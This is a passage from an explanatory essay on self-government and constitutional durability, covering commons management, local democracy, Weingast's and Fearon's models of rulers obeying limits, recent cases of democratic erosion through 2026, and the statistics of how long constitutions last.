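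Ostrom's explanation was that each farmer promises to keep the rules as long as most of the others do, which gives him his own reason to check that they are. Rotation means this checking takes almost no effort, because when a farmer at the end of his turn would like a little more water, the next one is already waiting at his gate. A small fine is enough to remind a usually honest neighbour of the rules, and it shows everyone else that the guards notice theft. A heavy fine might turn a man who is about to lose his crop against the system.

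Ostrom chose these cases because they had lasted, so they cannot show how often such arrangements succeed, and she called her list of principles "quite speculative". None of the communities had deep divisions of wealth, ethnicity or race. A community can also govern a pasture fairly among its members for five centuries and still exclude many of the people who live beside it. In 1483, residents of the Swiss village of Törbel founded an association to manage their alpine pasture. A rule of 1517 barred citizens from sending more cows up the mountain than they could feed through the winter, and the official who enforced it kept half of the fines. But a stranger who bought land in Törbel gained no right to use the common, and individual men inherited the grazing rights in these Swiss mountains.

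### A school for citizens

The French aristocrat Alexis de Tocqueville, who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832, thought local government also taught people how to be free. "Town-meetings are to liberty what primary schools are to science," he wrote in *Democracy in America*. If a New England town needed a school, its elected officers called the voters together and explained the need, the cost and the possible sites. The voters then chose a site, approved a tax and left the officers to carry out the decision. People who did this every year learned to argue, compromise and check accounts on matters they understood.

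Tocqueville also warns, in the translation reprinted by the Schumacher Center for a New Economics, that communal freedom is easy to destroy until it has become part of a people's customs through long legal recognition. His evidence was partly second-hand. According to The New York Review of Books, he never attended a town meeting.

*Long-Term Persistence* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2016) looked for lasting effects of local self-rule by comparing 5,368 towns in northern and central Italy. Some had been free cities in the Middle Ages, with their own consuls, courts and soldiers, while similar towns nearby had not. The former free cities now have about two more nonprofit organisations per thousand people than the others, where the average is 6.4. They are also about 40 percentage points more likely to have an organ-donor association, and their pupils cheat less in a national mathematics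 test. Cities that joined the league against Emperor Frederick I in the twelfth century have the most nonprofits today, followed by free cities that stayed neutral and then by his allies.

Guiso and colleagues tested whether the towns that became free already had some advantage, such as a good location, that still helps them. They looked at which towns had bishops, who made it easier for townspeople to form the sworn pacts from which free cities grew. In the north, towns that had a bishop before the year 1000 have more civic life today. In the south, where strong Norman kings prevented free cities from forming, towns with an early bishop show no clear difference in nonprofits or cheating, although they do have more organ-donor associations. Northern towns that gained a bishop only after 1400, too late to help found a free city, show no such advantage. This is good evidence that self-government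 itself mattered, though it does not rule out geography entirely. The effects also shrink by roughly half among the 400 largest towns. The free cities kept their independence for about 195 years on average, so the civic habits seem to have outlived the institutions by centuries.

Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *The Transmission of Democracy*, asked a similar question about the whole world. They used anthropologists' records of 1,265 ethnic groups to estimate the share of each country's people whose ancestors chose the village headman by consensus. They compared that share with the country's score on a democracy scale from −10 to +10, allowing for European ancestry and land quality. In 1850–1899, a country where everyone had such ancestors scored an estimated 3.6 points higher than one where no one did. The difference was 3.0 points in 1900–1949 and 2.0 in 1950–1999, though the last estimate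 is too imprecise to rule out no effect. A more typical difference in the share, about 0.44, corresponds to 1.6 points in the first period and 0.9 in the last. Some of the decline may come from the sample, which grew from 46 countries to 148.

The link is loose in individual countries. Botswana has held competitive elections since independence in 1966 but scores zero for traditional village democracy, while Somalia scores above 0.9. The measure may miss part of Botswana's history. It records how a headman took office, and Tswana chiefs inherited the position, but they customarily consulted the men of the community in a public assembly.

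The main criticism of such persistence studies is that neighbouring places resemble one another in many ways, so a thousand towns may provide far less independent evidence than a thousand separate experiments. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly re-examined 27 studies from leading journals. He replaced the historical cause in each with random numbers that varied smoothly across the map. In most cases the random numbers explained the modern outcome at least as well. Historians add that a correlation between 1176 and 2001 leaves out everything in between. The bishop test makes the Italian result stronger than most, but Giuliano and Nunn have no comparable test, so their result is better treated as suggestive.

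### Why rulers stopped consulting councils

Many societies besides the free cities governed themselves through councils. Stasavage (2020), in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, argues that this form of rule arose independently on several continents. The Huron of North America had village and central councils, and in 1519 the Spanish conqueror Hernán Cortés compared the government of Tlaxcala, in Mexico, to those of Venice and Genoa.

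Rulers had practical reasons to consult local people. A king who does not know whether a valley has harvested 100 sacks of grain or 200 must either ask for little and lose revenue, or ask for a lot and risk a revolt. Local people know the size of the harvest, and a council gives them a say in return for their information and cooperation. They can bargain harder if they can move elsewhere. In *Origins of Early Democracy*, Ahmed and Stasavage (2020) tested the role of information on a worldwide sample of premodern societies. Councils were more common where farmland quality varied more from place to place, which made harvests harder for an outsider to estimate. Their results also suggest that rulers could use a bureaucracy instead of a council.

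Stasavage attributes the decline of councils to changes that weakened this bargain. As states grew, attending a council meant a long journey. Sending representatives helped, but people at home still had to monitor them from a distance. Writing, land surveys and knowledge of soils let officials measure harvests without asking anyone. People also lost the power to leave as empty land ran out. China's Song emperors in 1086 and the Abbasid caliphs of Baghdad in 850 collected more than ten times the share of economic output that the kings of England and France did around 1300. Philip IV of France, who reigned from 1285 to 1314, had a permanent central staff of only a few dozen and had to negotiate with one local group after another for money.

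The order of events mattered. The Arab conquerors of Iraq had governed by consultation at home, but they inherited a working tax bureaucracy from the Persian empire they defeated, and their caliphs soon had little need for anyone's consent. *The Medieval Roots of Democracy* (2015) argues that Europe already had strong institutions to constrain rulers when large-scale state-building began there, after the sixteenth-century revolution in warfare. European rulers therefore had to build their bureaucracies alongside assemblies that could bargain over them. Local bodies thus survive best where they are established before the central government can rule without them, because a community that waits until the state is strong may have little left that the state needs.

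European assemblies often let towns bind their deputies with strict instructions, and some towns could refuse a central decision altogether. English kings ended such instructions early by requiring communities to send deputies with the power to commit them to whatever Parliament decided. This made England easier to govern but removed a local veto, and by the eighteenth century the jurist William Blackstone could describe Parliament as having "absolute despotic power".

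### When the local majority is the danger

Local customs can preserve hatred as well as cooperation. Guiso and colleagues cite Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, who found that anti-Semitism in Germany in the 1920s and 1930s followed patterns already visible around 1350.

The American South shows how much harm a self-governing region can do. From the 1890s, southern states used poll taxes, literacy tests and violence to stop Black citizens from voting. The number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904. Democracy Paradox's *David Stasavage* (2020) observes that white southerners believed their government was representative, while Black southerners faced a hostile authoritarian state. The region had elections, legislatures and a Bill of Rights throughout. The Jim Crow states confirmed Madison's expectation that factions would dominate small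 societies more easily than large ones.

Political scientists call unfree local governments within free countries authoritarian enclaves. In *Boundary Control* (2012), Edward Gibson compared the American South with provinces of Argentina and Mexico and found that local rulers survive by keeping conflicts local. They control local courts, newspapers and elections, and they make themselves useful to national politicians by delivering votes. For decades Democratic presidents needed southern members of Congress to pass their programmes, so they had a reason to leave the South alone. A free national government can therefore help keep authoritarian local rulers in power.

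The political scientist Daniel Treisman doubts that decentralisation has any general benefits. In *The Architecture of Government* (2007), he examined the usual arguments and found that each depended on special conditions. Local officials may know more about local needs, but a central government can also learn about them by posting agents in every town. Competition between towns for residents and investment may discourage theft, or it may lead towns to favour investors over everyone else. Extra vetoes protect existing policies, good or bad. He also found comparisons between countries inconclusive.

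Treisman's point about agents weakens the case for local government as a provider of services more than as a check on the centre. An agent posted by the centre can report that a town needs a bridge, but he is poorly placed to refuse an unjust order because the centre can replace him. Treisman's point about vetoes is harder to answer, since the powers that let northern states obstruct the recapture of fugitive slaves also let southern states resist civil rights.

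### When each level can protect people from the other

A central government can protect individuals from a local one if they can reach it without going through local rulers. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 sent federal examiners to register voters in parts of the South and required many local governments there to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. In Mississippi, registration among Black adults rose from about 7 to 60 percent within roughly two years. By 1965, Black voters who had moved north had become important in national elections, so presidents had more to lose by ignoring them.

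Courts can extend rights that a local majority refuses to grant. In Appenzell Innerrhoden, a Swiss canton whose citizens vote by raising their hands in an open-air assembly, the men refused in April 1990 to let women vote in cantonal affairs. Although the assembly let men participate directly in government, women could not use it to change the rules because they had no vote there. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court overruled the men that November.

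To protect people from central government, a local authority needs money it raises itself and elections that central government does not run. It also needs a legal status that a hostile national majority cannot easily remove. The Greater London Council lacked this last protection. Its Labour leaders campaigned against Margaret Thatcher's government, which abolished the council in 1986 through an ordinary act of Parliament. An American state is much safer because Congress cannot dissolve it.

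The freedom to move makes local power less dangerous, because people can leave a bad town far more easily than a bad country. About six million Black Americans left the South between 1910 and 1970. But people who leave need somewhere to go, and communities often exclude outsiders, as Törbel excluded them from its pasture. During the Depression, California made it a crime to bring a poor person into the state, until the Supreme Court struck the law down in 1941.

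## Why do rulers obey limits, and why do voters sometimes remove them?

The Supreme Court judges who struck down California's law in 1941 commanded no police or soldiers, yet the state gave way. A court can send officers to seize the property of a firm that breaks a contract, but nobody can do the same to a national government that breaks its own constitution. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton describe the elderly judges of a constitutional court as "long on right but short on might". A lasting constitution therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that rulers obey its limits because they would lose more than they gain by breaking them. People inside the country must be willing and able to impose those losses.

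### One ruler and two groups

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, the American political scientist Barry Weingast (1997) used a simple game to show why it is hard for citizens to coordinate in defence of their rights. A ruler governs two groups, A and B. He can respect the rights of both, or seize property from one or both. Each group then decides separately whether to resist. A group that resists suffers some loss from doing so, and resistance succeeds only if both groups take part.

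For example, suppose each group starts with 8, the ruler can seize 3 from A, a group that resists loses 1, and holding office is worth 2 to the ruler.

| What happens | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler respects both groups | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| He seizes 3 from A and neither group resists | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| He seizes 3 from A and only A resists | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| He seizes 3 from A and only B resists | 5 | 5 | 7 |
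| He seizes 3 from A and both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Once the ruler has robbed group A, group B can only lose by helping A, since it keeps 8 if it stands aside and 7 if it resists. A can foresee this and submits, because resisting alone would leave it with 4 instead of 5. The ruler can make his position safer by giving B a third of the loot, which raises B's total to 9 and still leaves the ruler with a gain.

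B has a reason to help only if it thinks about later years, when the ruler might try to rob B and would need A to stand aside. Suppose B values each year at 0.9 times the year before. Avoiding a loss of 3 in every future year is then worth 27, so B should give up 1 now to help A if it sees more than about a 4 percent chance each year of being robbed itself. This assumes that a joint defence today would deter every later attempt, and that standing aside would end any hope of A's help. A ruler who convinces B that it will never be robbed can keep robbing A indefinitely.

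Weingast applied the model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. In the early 1680s Charles II revoked the charters of towns that elected his opponents, the Whigs, and the rival Tories let him do it. His brother James II then used similar powers against the Tories. Leaders of both parties invited the Dutch prince William of Orange to intervene, and James fled. The two hostile parties had briefly shared an enemy, and they used the moment to agree on limits on royal power. The Bill of Rights of 1689 listed things no monarch could do without Parliament's consent, including suspending laws, raising taxes and keeping an army in peacetime. Constitutions often come out of such crises, as Weingast (2005) observed in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*.

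### What a written limit adds

Agreement on the ruler's limits matters because each group has to guess whether the other will resist. Suppose the ruler seizes 3 from each of two groups. A group that submits keeps 5. If it resists, it ends up with 7 if the other group joins in and 4 if it does not, so resistance is worthwhile only if the chance of the other group joining is at least one in three. If both groups put that chance at 20 percent, they will submit, although both would be better off resisting together. At 40 percent, both will resist, and a ruler who expects that will leave them alone.

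A clear written rule can move people from 20 percent to 40. Elkins and colleagues argue that Madison's "parchment barriers" work this way if they work at all. A text that defines a violation in advance lets each citizen expect others to recognise it too. Game theorists call such a shared reference point a focal point.

On 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it. Within about three hours, 190 of its 300 members got into the building, some by climbing the fence, and all voted to end martial law, including 18 from Yoon's own party. Yoon gave in before dawn, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. A vaguer clause, such as one permitting martial law for as long as necessary, would have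 given the legislators, the crowd outside and the soldiers much more to disagree about.

Experiments support the importance of communication. Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui had volunteers play a version of Weingast's game for money. In *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (2015), they found that leaders robbed their subordinates, and subordinates resisted, equally often whether each player was one person or a small group. Letting the subordinates talk helped deter the leader in both cases. But in *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, they found that leaders who could read the messages used them to choose whom to rob. The volunteers risked a few dollars and could not be arrested, so the experiments are better evidence of how coordination works than of how often people manage it in real life.

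Courts can supply focal points that a constitution's text lacks. Mittal and Weingast, in *Constitutional Stability and the Deferential Court*, argue that the United States Supreme Court does this by ruling on what counts as a breach, and that it succeeds because it seldom strays far from public opinion. A ruling that hardly anyone supports will not bring people into the streets when a president ignores it. This limits how far unelected judges can thwart the majority, which lawyers often worry about, but it also means that a court that relies on public support is least useful to an unpopular minority.

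Mittal and Weingast add that a constitution must keep the stakes of politics low. People who expect to lose their land, their faith or their lives after an election will back a coup to prevent it, as many did in Spain in 1936 and Chile in 1973. According to Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), new democracies therefore need to give the old regime's supporters some reason to follow the rules too. Chile did so after 1990 by leaving its former dictator, Augusto Pinochet, in command of the army for eight years and then making him a senator for life.

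Such bargains can protect injustice. *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (Mittal and Weingast, 2013) concludes that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800 except over slavery. For decades Congress reassured slaveholders by admitting free and slave states in rough balance, which let the South block hostile laws in the Senate. The balance ended in 1850, and eleven states seceded after Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860. By then almost four million people were living in slavery under the constitution that these reassurances had preserved. The model explains why limits last, whether or not they are just, but it offers no remedy for a group that has no means of punishing a ruler.

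Rulers sometimes want limits on their own power because those limits help them win support. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) describes a contender for power who needs captains to fight for him now in return for rewards later. The captains know that once he has won, he would rather keep the rewards. He can make his promises believable by creating a court or council where his supporters meet, hear each other's complaints and can bring him down together if he cheats one of them. This helps to explain why even kings and dictators have put up with councils of nobles or generals, but such councils protect only the people whose help the ruler needs.

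### Why losers step down

The hardest limit for a ruler to obey is leaving office after losing an election. Losers may accept defeat because they hope to win next time, but only under conditions that Adam Przeworski set out in *Democracy and the Market* (1991). *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006) restates these conditions as a simple calculation for two parties, the rich and the poor. They can take turns in power through elections, or fight for permanent control and destroy part of the country's wealth.

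Suppose a fight would destroy a fifth of the country's wealth, and the rich would have a 70 percent chance of winning it. Fighting is then worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 percent of that wealth to them, so they will accept elections if they expect to win at least 56 percent of the time. The poor, with a 30 percent chance of winning a fight, will accept elections if they expect to win at least 24 percent of the time. Both sides therefore prefer voting if the rich win between 56 and 76 percent of elections. If the rich have the army behind them but win only 30 percent of elections, they will do better with a coup. On this account, democracy is safest when a party's chance of winning elections roughly matches its chance of winning a fight, and more destructive wars widen the range in which democracy can survive.

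Fearon thinks this argument does not explain why anyone would hold elections, because the parties have alternatives that don't involve voting. If they only want to take turns, they could toss a coin weighted to match their military strength. If they dislike risk, they could do better still by letting one ruler stay on and divide the wealth between them, under threat of a fight if he cheats.

Fearon's own explanation is that people learn from elections what others know. In his model, a ruler decides each year how much of a fixed sum to give to each citizen and keeps the rest. Citizens can protest, which is a burden to each protester, and the ruler falls if enough of them do. If everyone can see what everyone receives, the threat of protest can deter the ruler from keeping too much. But a farmer whose road has washed away cannot tell whether his village was unlucky or the whole country is being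 robbed. Fearon shows that when citizens see only what they themselves receive, and small protests go unnoticed, the ruler takes everything in every equilibrium.

Elections help in two ways. Everyone knows when the vote is due, so if the ruler cancels it or rigs it blatantly, everyone notices and knows that others have noticed too. The result also combines millions of private experiences into a public number. Without elections, citizens who judge the ruler by imperfect evidence must occasionally revolt against one who was merely unlucky, or the threat of revolt would lose its force. With elections, that threat can be enough to make him leave without a revolt.

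Serbia followed this pattern in 2000. Slobodan Milošević lost the first round of a presidential election, his electoral commission denied that the winner had a majority, and on 5 October hundreds of thousands of people protested in Belgrade. He resigned the next day. But a public signal fails if the armed forces ignore it. In July 2024 Venezuela's opposition published tally sheets from most of the country's voting machines, which showed its candidate winning by about two to one. The army stood by Nicolás Maduro, and he began another term in January 2025.

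Whether a ruler obeys limits can depend on the choices of a few military commanders. Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's presidency in October 2022 by less than two percentage points. The heads of the army and the air force later testified that he had discussed with them ways to overturn the result and that they had refused to help. In September 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison for plotting a coup.

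### What a president weighs in a crisis

Elkins and colleagues describe an executive's choice to break a constitution as a decision tree. An event such as a war or a crash changes what he stands to gain, and he then decides whether to overstep his limits. If he does, he can work within the constitution, by amending it or getting a court to reinterpret it, or go outside it, by suspending or replacing it. At the end of each branch, the people who might enforce the limits either punish him or acquiesce, and he chooses with their likely response in mind.

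Suppose a president would gain 20 by ignoring a limit but lose 100 if punished for it, and he thinks the chance of punishment is 40 percent. The expected penalty is 40, so he obeys. If a war then raises his gain to 50, he breaks the limit. He would still obey if he thought the chance of punishment was 60 percent.

Now suppose that he could get 70 percent of what he wants by amending the constitution, with no risk of punishment, but that the effort and concessions required would reduce his gain by 10. In the war, amendment would gain him 35 − 10 = 25 and defiance only 50 − 40 = 10, so he amends the constitution, and it survives in a revised form. In peacetime, he would have obeyed a rigid constitution, but amendment would gain him 14 − 10 = 4, so he amends it then too. Easy amendment therefore leads rulers to revise the constitution lawfully in some cases where they would otherwise have broken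 it, and in some where they would otherwise have obeyed it.

Latin American presidents who wanted to stay in office have voided, replaced or amended their constitutions. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred Getúlio Vargas from seeking re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. Few people defended the 1934 constitution, which had been in force for only three years. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela could not get amendments through hostile legislatures, so they replaced their constitutions in 1993 and 1999. In Argentina, Brazil and Colombia, where amendment was easier, presidents changed the term limits and kept the rest of the constitution.

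Elkins and colleagues contrast these cases with Mexico, where the constitution of 1917 limited presidents to one term and, in their account, widespread respect for the document has protected the limit ever since. But in 1927 Mexico's Congress amended the rule to let Álvaro Obregón return to the presidency, and he won the election of 1928. An assassin killed him before he could take office, and Congress restored the full ban in 1933. The limit has held since then, including through seven decades in which one party won every presidential election.

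El Salvador shows how far a president can go in removing limits on his power while formally keeping the constitution. In May 2021, on the first day of a new legislature, President Nayib Bukele's party replaced the judges of the constitutional chamber. Four months later, the new judges reinterpreted a ban on consecutive terms so that he could run again. He won in 2024 with about 85 percent of the vote, and in July 2025 his party's legislators abolished presidential term limits. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions last longer if they are easy to amend, but El Salvador's 1983 constitution remains in force without one of its central limits.

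An independent court can stop the same manoeuvre if the president expects others to support the court's ruling. In 2010 Colombia's Constitutional Court blocked a referendum that would have let the popular president Álvaro Uribe seek a third consecutive term. He accepted the ruling and left office that August.

### Why a majority may prefer an unchecked president

In the models of Weingast and Fearon, citizens want to keep the ruler within his limits and struggle only to act together. Bukele's popularity suggests that some citizens do not want those limits, and majorities have sometimes voted to remove them. Madison and most economists have held that checks reduce what politicians can steal, which would make removing them look like a mistake. Acemoglu and colleagues set out conditions under which it would not be one.

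In their model, a poor majority elects a president who cares about both his own money and the incomes of the poor. The rich are too few to win elections, but they may organise and bribe him. Voters decide beforehand, in a referendum, whether the constitution should include checks. Suppose taxes can raise at most 100. An unchecked president takes 30 and gives the poor 70. With checks, a legislator can take away anything the president tries to keep, so he keeps nothing and the poor receive the full 100, unless the rich bribe him.

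Checks make a president cheap to bribe. A president who has already taken $30 for himself values one more dollar no more highly than a dollar for the poor. The rich would have to pay him at least a dollar for each dollar of redistribution he cancelled, so they would gain nothing from bribing him. A president whom checks have kept from taking anything values his first few dollars very highly. If he cares enough about money, a modest bribe will persuade him to give the poor nothing.

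Poor voters therefore choose between removing the checks, which gives them a certain 70, and keeping them, which gives them 100 if the rich fail to organise a bribe and nothing if the rich succeed. If the chance of a bribe is one in two, keeping the checks is worth 50 on average, so poor voters will vote to remove them. They will keep the checks if the chance is below 30 percent.

If honest courts can be relied on to prevent half of all bribery, the chance of a bribe falls from one in two to one in four, and checks become the better choice again. This suggests that voters stop relying on legislatures partly because they already distrust judges. Large oil revenues make removing checks more attractive. If the state can collect 200 and the president still takes only 30, the poor are better off without checks once the chance of a bribe passes 15 percent. In a variant of the model, greater inequality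 also makes removal more likely. The rich can even lose their influence by being too well organised, because voters who expect them to bribe every president will remove the checks.

Three referendums gave Acemoglu and colleagues their main evidence.

| Country and date of vote | Share in favour | Some effects of the new constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, December 1999 | 72 percent | A single legislative chamber that could grant the president wide decree powers |
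| Ecuador, September 2008 | 64 percent | A president who could dissolve the legislature and run for two more terms |
| Bolivia, January 2009 | 61 percent | A second consecutive term, and easier confirmation of the president's appointees |

In all three countries, leaders had recently won on promises to the poor and then abandoned those promises. In Ecuador, popular uprisings drove out two presidents who had done this, Abdalá Bucaram and Lucio Gutiérrez. Rafael Correa, who became president in 2007, told his supporters, "We won the elections, but not power." He said the banks, the old parties and the media held power. His party ran no candidates for Congress and focused instead on a constitutional convention, where it won 80 of the 130 seats. The convention's first act was to dissolve Congress. In Bolivia, the share of people satisfied with democracy rose from 24 percent in 2005 to 50 percent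 in 2009, the year the new constitution took effect.

This evidence fits the model, but it also fits other explanations. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that it does not establish the mechanism, and that none of these presidents argued that checks made politicians cheaper to bribe. Other scholars explain Chávez's rise by economic decline, by high oil prices that paid for his programmes, or by disgust with corrupt parties. Voters who simply adored a leader and hated his opponents would have voted the same way. Acemoglu and colleagues also selected countries where checks were dismantled, so their cases cannot show how often voters who fear a rich elite decide to keep checks.

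A larger problem is that the model stops after one election. Its voters pay the president's 30 for their choice, but never have to find out whether they can still dismiss him. Bolivians had to find out after February 2016, when they voted by 51 to 49 percent against letting Evo Morales run for a fourth term. The following year the constitutional tribunal ruled that he could run anyway. Its members had come from a list drawn up by a legislature his party dominated. Ecuador's voters were luckier. Correa left office in 2017 after choosing a successor who turned against him, and in 2018 about 64 percent of voters chose to restore term limits, the same share that had approved his constitution ten years earlier.

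### Whose violations do voters punish?

Rich democracies have less reason to fear that a small elite will buy every president, but their voters may tolerate breaches because they dislike the other party more than the breaches. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik measured this in *Democracy in America?* (2020) by asking 1,691 Americans to choose repeatedly between two imaginary candidates for a state legislature who differed in party, policies and personal background. Some candidates also held an undemocratic position, such as wanting fewer polling stations in areas that supported the other party, or wanting the governor to ignore rulings by judges from the other party.

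Taking an undemocratic position reduced a candidate's support by about 12 percent on average. Most of that loss came from voters who could punish the candidate without giving up much else. When the only alternative belonged to the opposing party, few voters switched, and the further apart the candidates were on policy, the fewer did. Graham and Svolik estimated that in a realistic contest only about 3.5 percent of voters would abandon their own party's candidate for violating democratic principles.

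Graham and Svolik also checked this against a real case. In May 2017, the day before a special election for Montana's seat in Congress, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by post, so the researchers could compare votes cast before and after the attack. Gianforte lost support in politically moderate precincts but not in strongly Republican ones, and he won the seat.

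If 3.5 percent of voters switch sides, the gap between the candidates moves by 7 percentage points, which would overturn many close results but no safe ones. Janet Malzahn and Andrew Hall found evidence of an effect of about this size in later elections. Among Republicans who ran for statewide office in 2022, those who denied the result of the 2020 presidential election did roughly two to three points worse than the rest. Several of them lost by less than that, including Kari Lake, who lost the race for governor of Arizona by less than one point.

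Svolik and three colleagues later ran similar experiments in seven European countries and reported in 2023 that tolerance of undemocratic candidates was concentrated among supporters of the far right and people with little interest in politics. Suthan Krishnarajan's *Rationalizing Democracy* (2023) found that people who liked a politician's policy tended to judge his undemocratic conduct as democratic, so they did not see themselves as trading democracy for policy. This is a more serious problem for Weingast's theory than plain partisanship would be. A written limit coordinates resistance only if both groups can recognise a breach, and Krishnarajan's subjects disagreed about whether one had occurred.

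Voters may also weaken a check because they believe their opponents have already stopped respecting limits. In August 2025, at President Donald Trump's urging, Texas Republicans redrew the state's congressional districts to try to win up to five more seats. That November, about 64 percent of California voters approved replacing their independent commission's congressional map through 2030 with one designed to win five more seats for Democrats. Many supporters of the measure said they disliked gerrymandering but would not give it up alone. Like Weingast's group B, they were weighing what they would gain from restraint if the other side showed none.

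### Erosion and resilience up to late 2026

Researchers disagree about how widespread these failures are. V-Dem, an institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks thousands of experts to score every country's institutions each year. Its *Democracy Report 2026* found that more than forty countries were becoming less democratic. It also downgraded the United States from liberal democracy to electoral democracy, a category for countries with competitive elections but weaker restraints on the executive. The United States had been in the higher category for about half a century.

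Expert scores can reflect the experts' mood. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that measures requiring less judgment, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade. Defenders of the expert scores reply that modern leaders weaken courts and broadcasters long before they stop losing elections, so counting defeats detects the damage late. Poland offers evidence for both sides. The Law and Justice party spent eight years filling the country's courts and state media with loyalists, but still lost its parliamentary majority in October 2023. Presidents allied with the party then used their veto to obstruct the new government's attempts to repair the courts.

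In the United States, the penalty a president can expect for overstepping his powers has fallen. The Supreme Court ruled in July 2024 that former presidents have broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. On returning to office in January 2025, Trump granted clemency to about 1,500 people charged over the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Given that precedent, anyone a future president asks to break the law for him might expect clemency too.

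The Court has also let Trump weaken officials whom Congress meant to keep independent. In 1935 it ruled that Congress could protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices business, from dismissal without good cause. But in May 2025 it let Trump remove members of two labour boards with similar protection while their lawsuits went on, and in September it did the same with a trade commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter. It was more cautious about the central bank, letting Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss, keep her post while it considered her case.

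The same judges have been firmer on emergency powers. In December 2025 they refused to let Trump deploy National Guard troops around Chicago against the Illinois governor's wishes while that dispute continued. In February 2026 they ruled six to three that a 1977 law on economic emergencies did not allow him to impose tariffs. Two of his three appointees joined the majority. Trump attacked the decision but did not defy it. He announced new tariffs under a different statute, which caps them at 15 percent and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them. In the terms used by Elkins and colleagues, he looked for another way to act within the law after the Court ruled out the one he preferred.

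Congress has done less. It can vote to end a national emergency, but since a 1983 Supreme Court decision the president has been able to veto that vote. A president can therefore keep emergency powers that Congress meant to be temporary unless two thirds of both houses vote to override the veto.

In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). When they take control in January 2027, they will be able to subpoena officials, refuse to fund programmes and reject the president's nominees, but they will need Republican votes to override his vetoes. The result is good evidence that American elections can still take power away from a governing party, but much weaker evidence that voters were punishing breaches of constitutional limits, because the president's party has lost House seats in all but two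 midterm elections since the Second World War.

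## How long have constitutions and free governments lasted?

The constitution under which Americans held those elections took effect in 1789 and is usually regarded as the oldest written national constitution still in force. Most others have lasted for much less time. Elkins and colleagues traced the constitutional history of every independent state except Britain from 1789 to 2006 and counted 792 constitutional systems. Governments had replaced 518 of them and suspended another 82, leaving 192 in force.

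A constitution's measured lifespan depends on which changes count as amendments and which as replacements. Elkins and colleagues called a change an amendment if it followed the procedure in the existing text, and a replacement if it did not. By that test, the American constitution replaced the Articles of Confederation, because the Philadelphia convention ignored the Articles' rules for changing them. The difference is sometimes only formal, since South Korea has rebuilt its whole system several times through amendments. But replacements usually change much more than amendments do. Across 92 features of the texts, new constitutions had a correlation of 0.53 with the ones they replaced, while amended constitutions had a correlation of 0.98 with their earlier versions.

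### Typical lifespans and yearly risk

The typical lifespan of a constitution can be given as a mean or as a median, the age by which half have ended. A few very old constitutions can pull the mean well above the median. In an early draft from 2006, Elkins and colleagues reported a mean of 14.9 years and a median of only eight. Their 2007 paper covered more constitutions and allowed for the unknown final lifespans of those still in force. It estimated that half end by age 18. Its mean was lower, at 17 years, probably because it counts the years of surviving constitutions only up to 2006. The conclusion of their 2009 book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives a life expectancy of 19 years. Thomas Jefferson proposed the same figure in 1789 as the age at which every constitution should expire, so that each generation could write its own.

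About 7 percent of constitutions lasted less than two years, and an estimated 19 percent last at least 50. The mean lifespan was 32 years in Western Europe, 19 in Asia, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. The average fell from 21 years up to the First World War to 12 since then. Even very old constitutions can be replaced, as Sweden's was in 1974 after 165 years.

These lifespans imply a hazard rate, which is the chance that an institution in place at the start of a year ends during that year. If the hazard rate h never changes and half of all constitutions end within nineteen years, then (1 − h)¹⁹ = 0.5, so h is about 3.6 percent. At that rate, a constitution has a 2.6 percent chance of lasting a century. If nineteen years were the mean instead of the median, the yearly risk would be one in nineteen, or 5.3 percent, and the chance of lasting a century would be less than half a percent.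 For an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the yearly risk would need to be about 0.07 percent, roughly a fiftieth of the historical 3.6 percent.

Constitutions do not all face the same risk of ending. If each had a 3.6 percent chance of ending every year, the American one would have had about one chance in 5,700 of lasting its 237 years. Suppose that 1,000 governments start together. Half are fragile, with a 5 percent chance of ending each year, and half are durable, with a 0.2 percent chance. After a century, about 3 fragile governments and 409 durable ones remain, a survival rate of 41 percent. Nearly all the survivors are durable, so about 81 percent of them will last a second century. The average yearly risk has fallen from 2.6 percent to 0.23 percent because nearly all the fragile governments have ended, even though each remaining government faces the same risk as before.

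Old age can therefore be evidence of strength without being a cause of it. Real constitutions may also become harder to break with age, as citizens grow attached to them and learn what they require. But Elkins and colleagues found that the risk of a constitution ending peaked at around ten and thirty-five years, and did not begin to fall until almost fifty. The early loss of fragile constitutions would by itself make the risk decline steadily, so it cannot explain those peaks. Few constitutions last far beyond fifty years, so there is little evidence about what happens later. Even the durable governments in the example would have only a 14 percent chance of lasting a millennium.

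### What makes a constitution last

Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions year by year in 185 countries to find out what affects these risks. They used a model in which the underlying risk could rise or fall as a constitution aged, and estimated how much each condition multiplied that risk.

| Condition | Yearly risk multiplied by |
|---|---|
| A coup in the same year or the previous two | 2.2 |
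| Defeat in war | 1.5 |
| A ten-point fall towards dictatorship on a 21-point scale | 2.4 |
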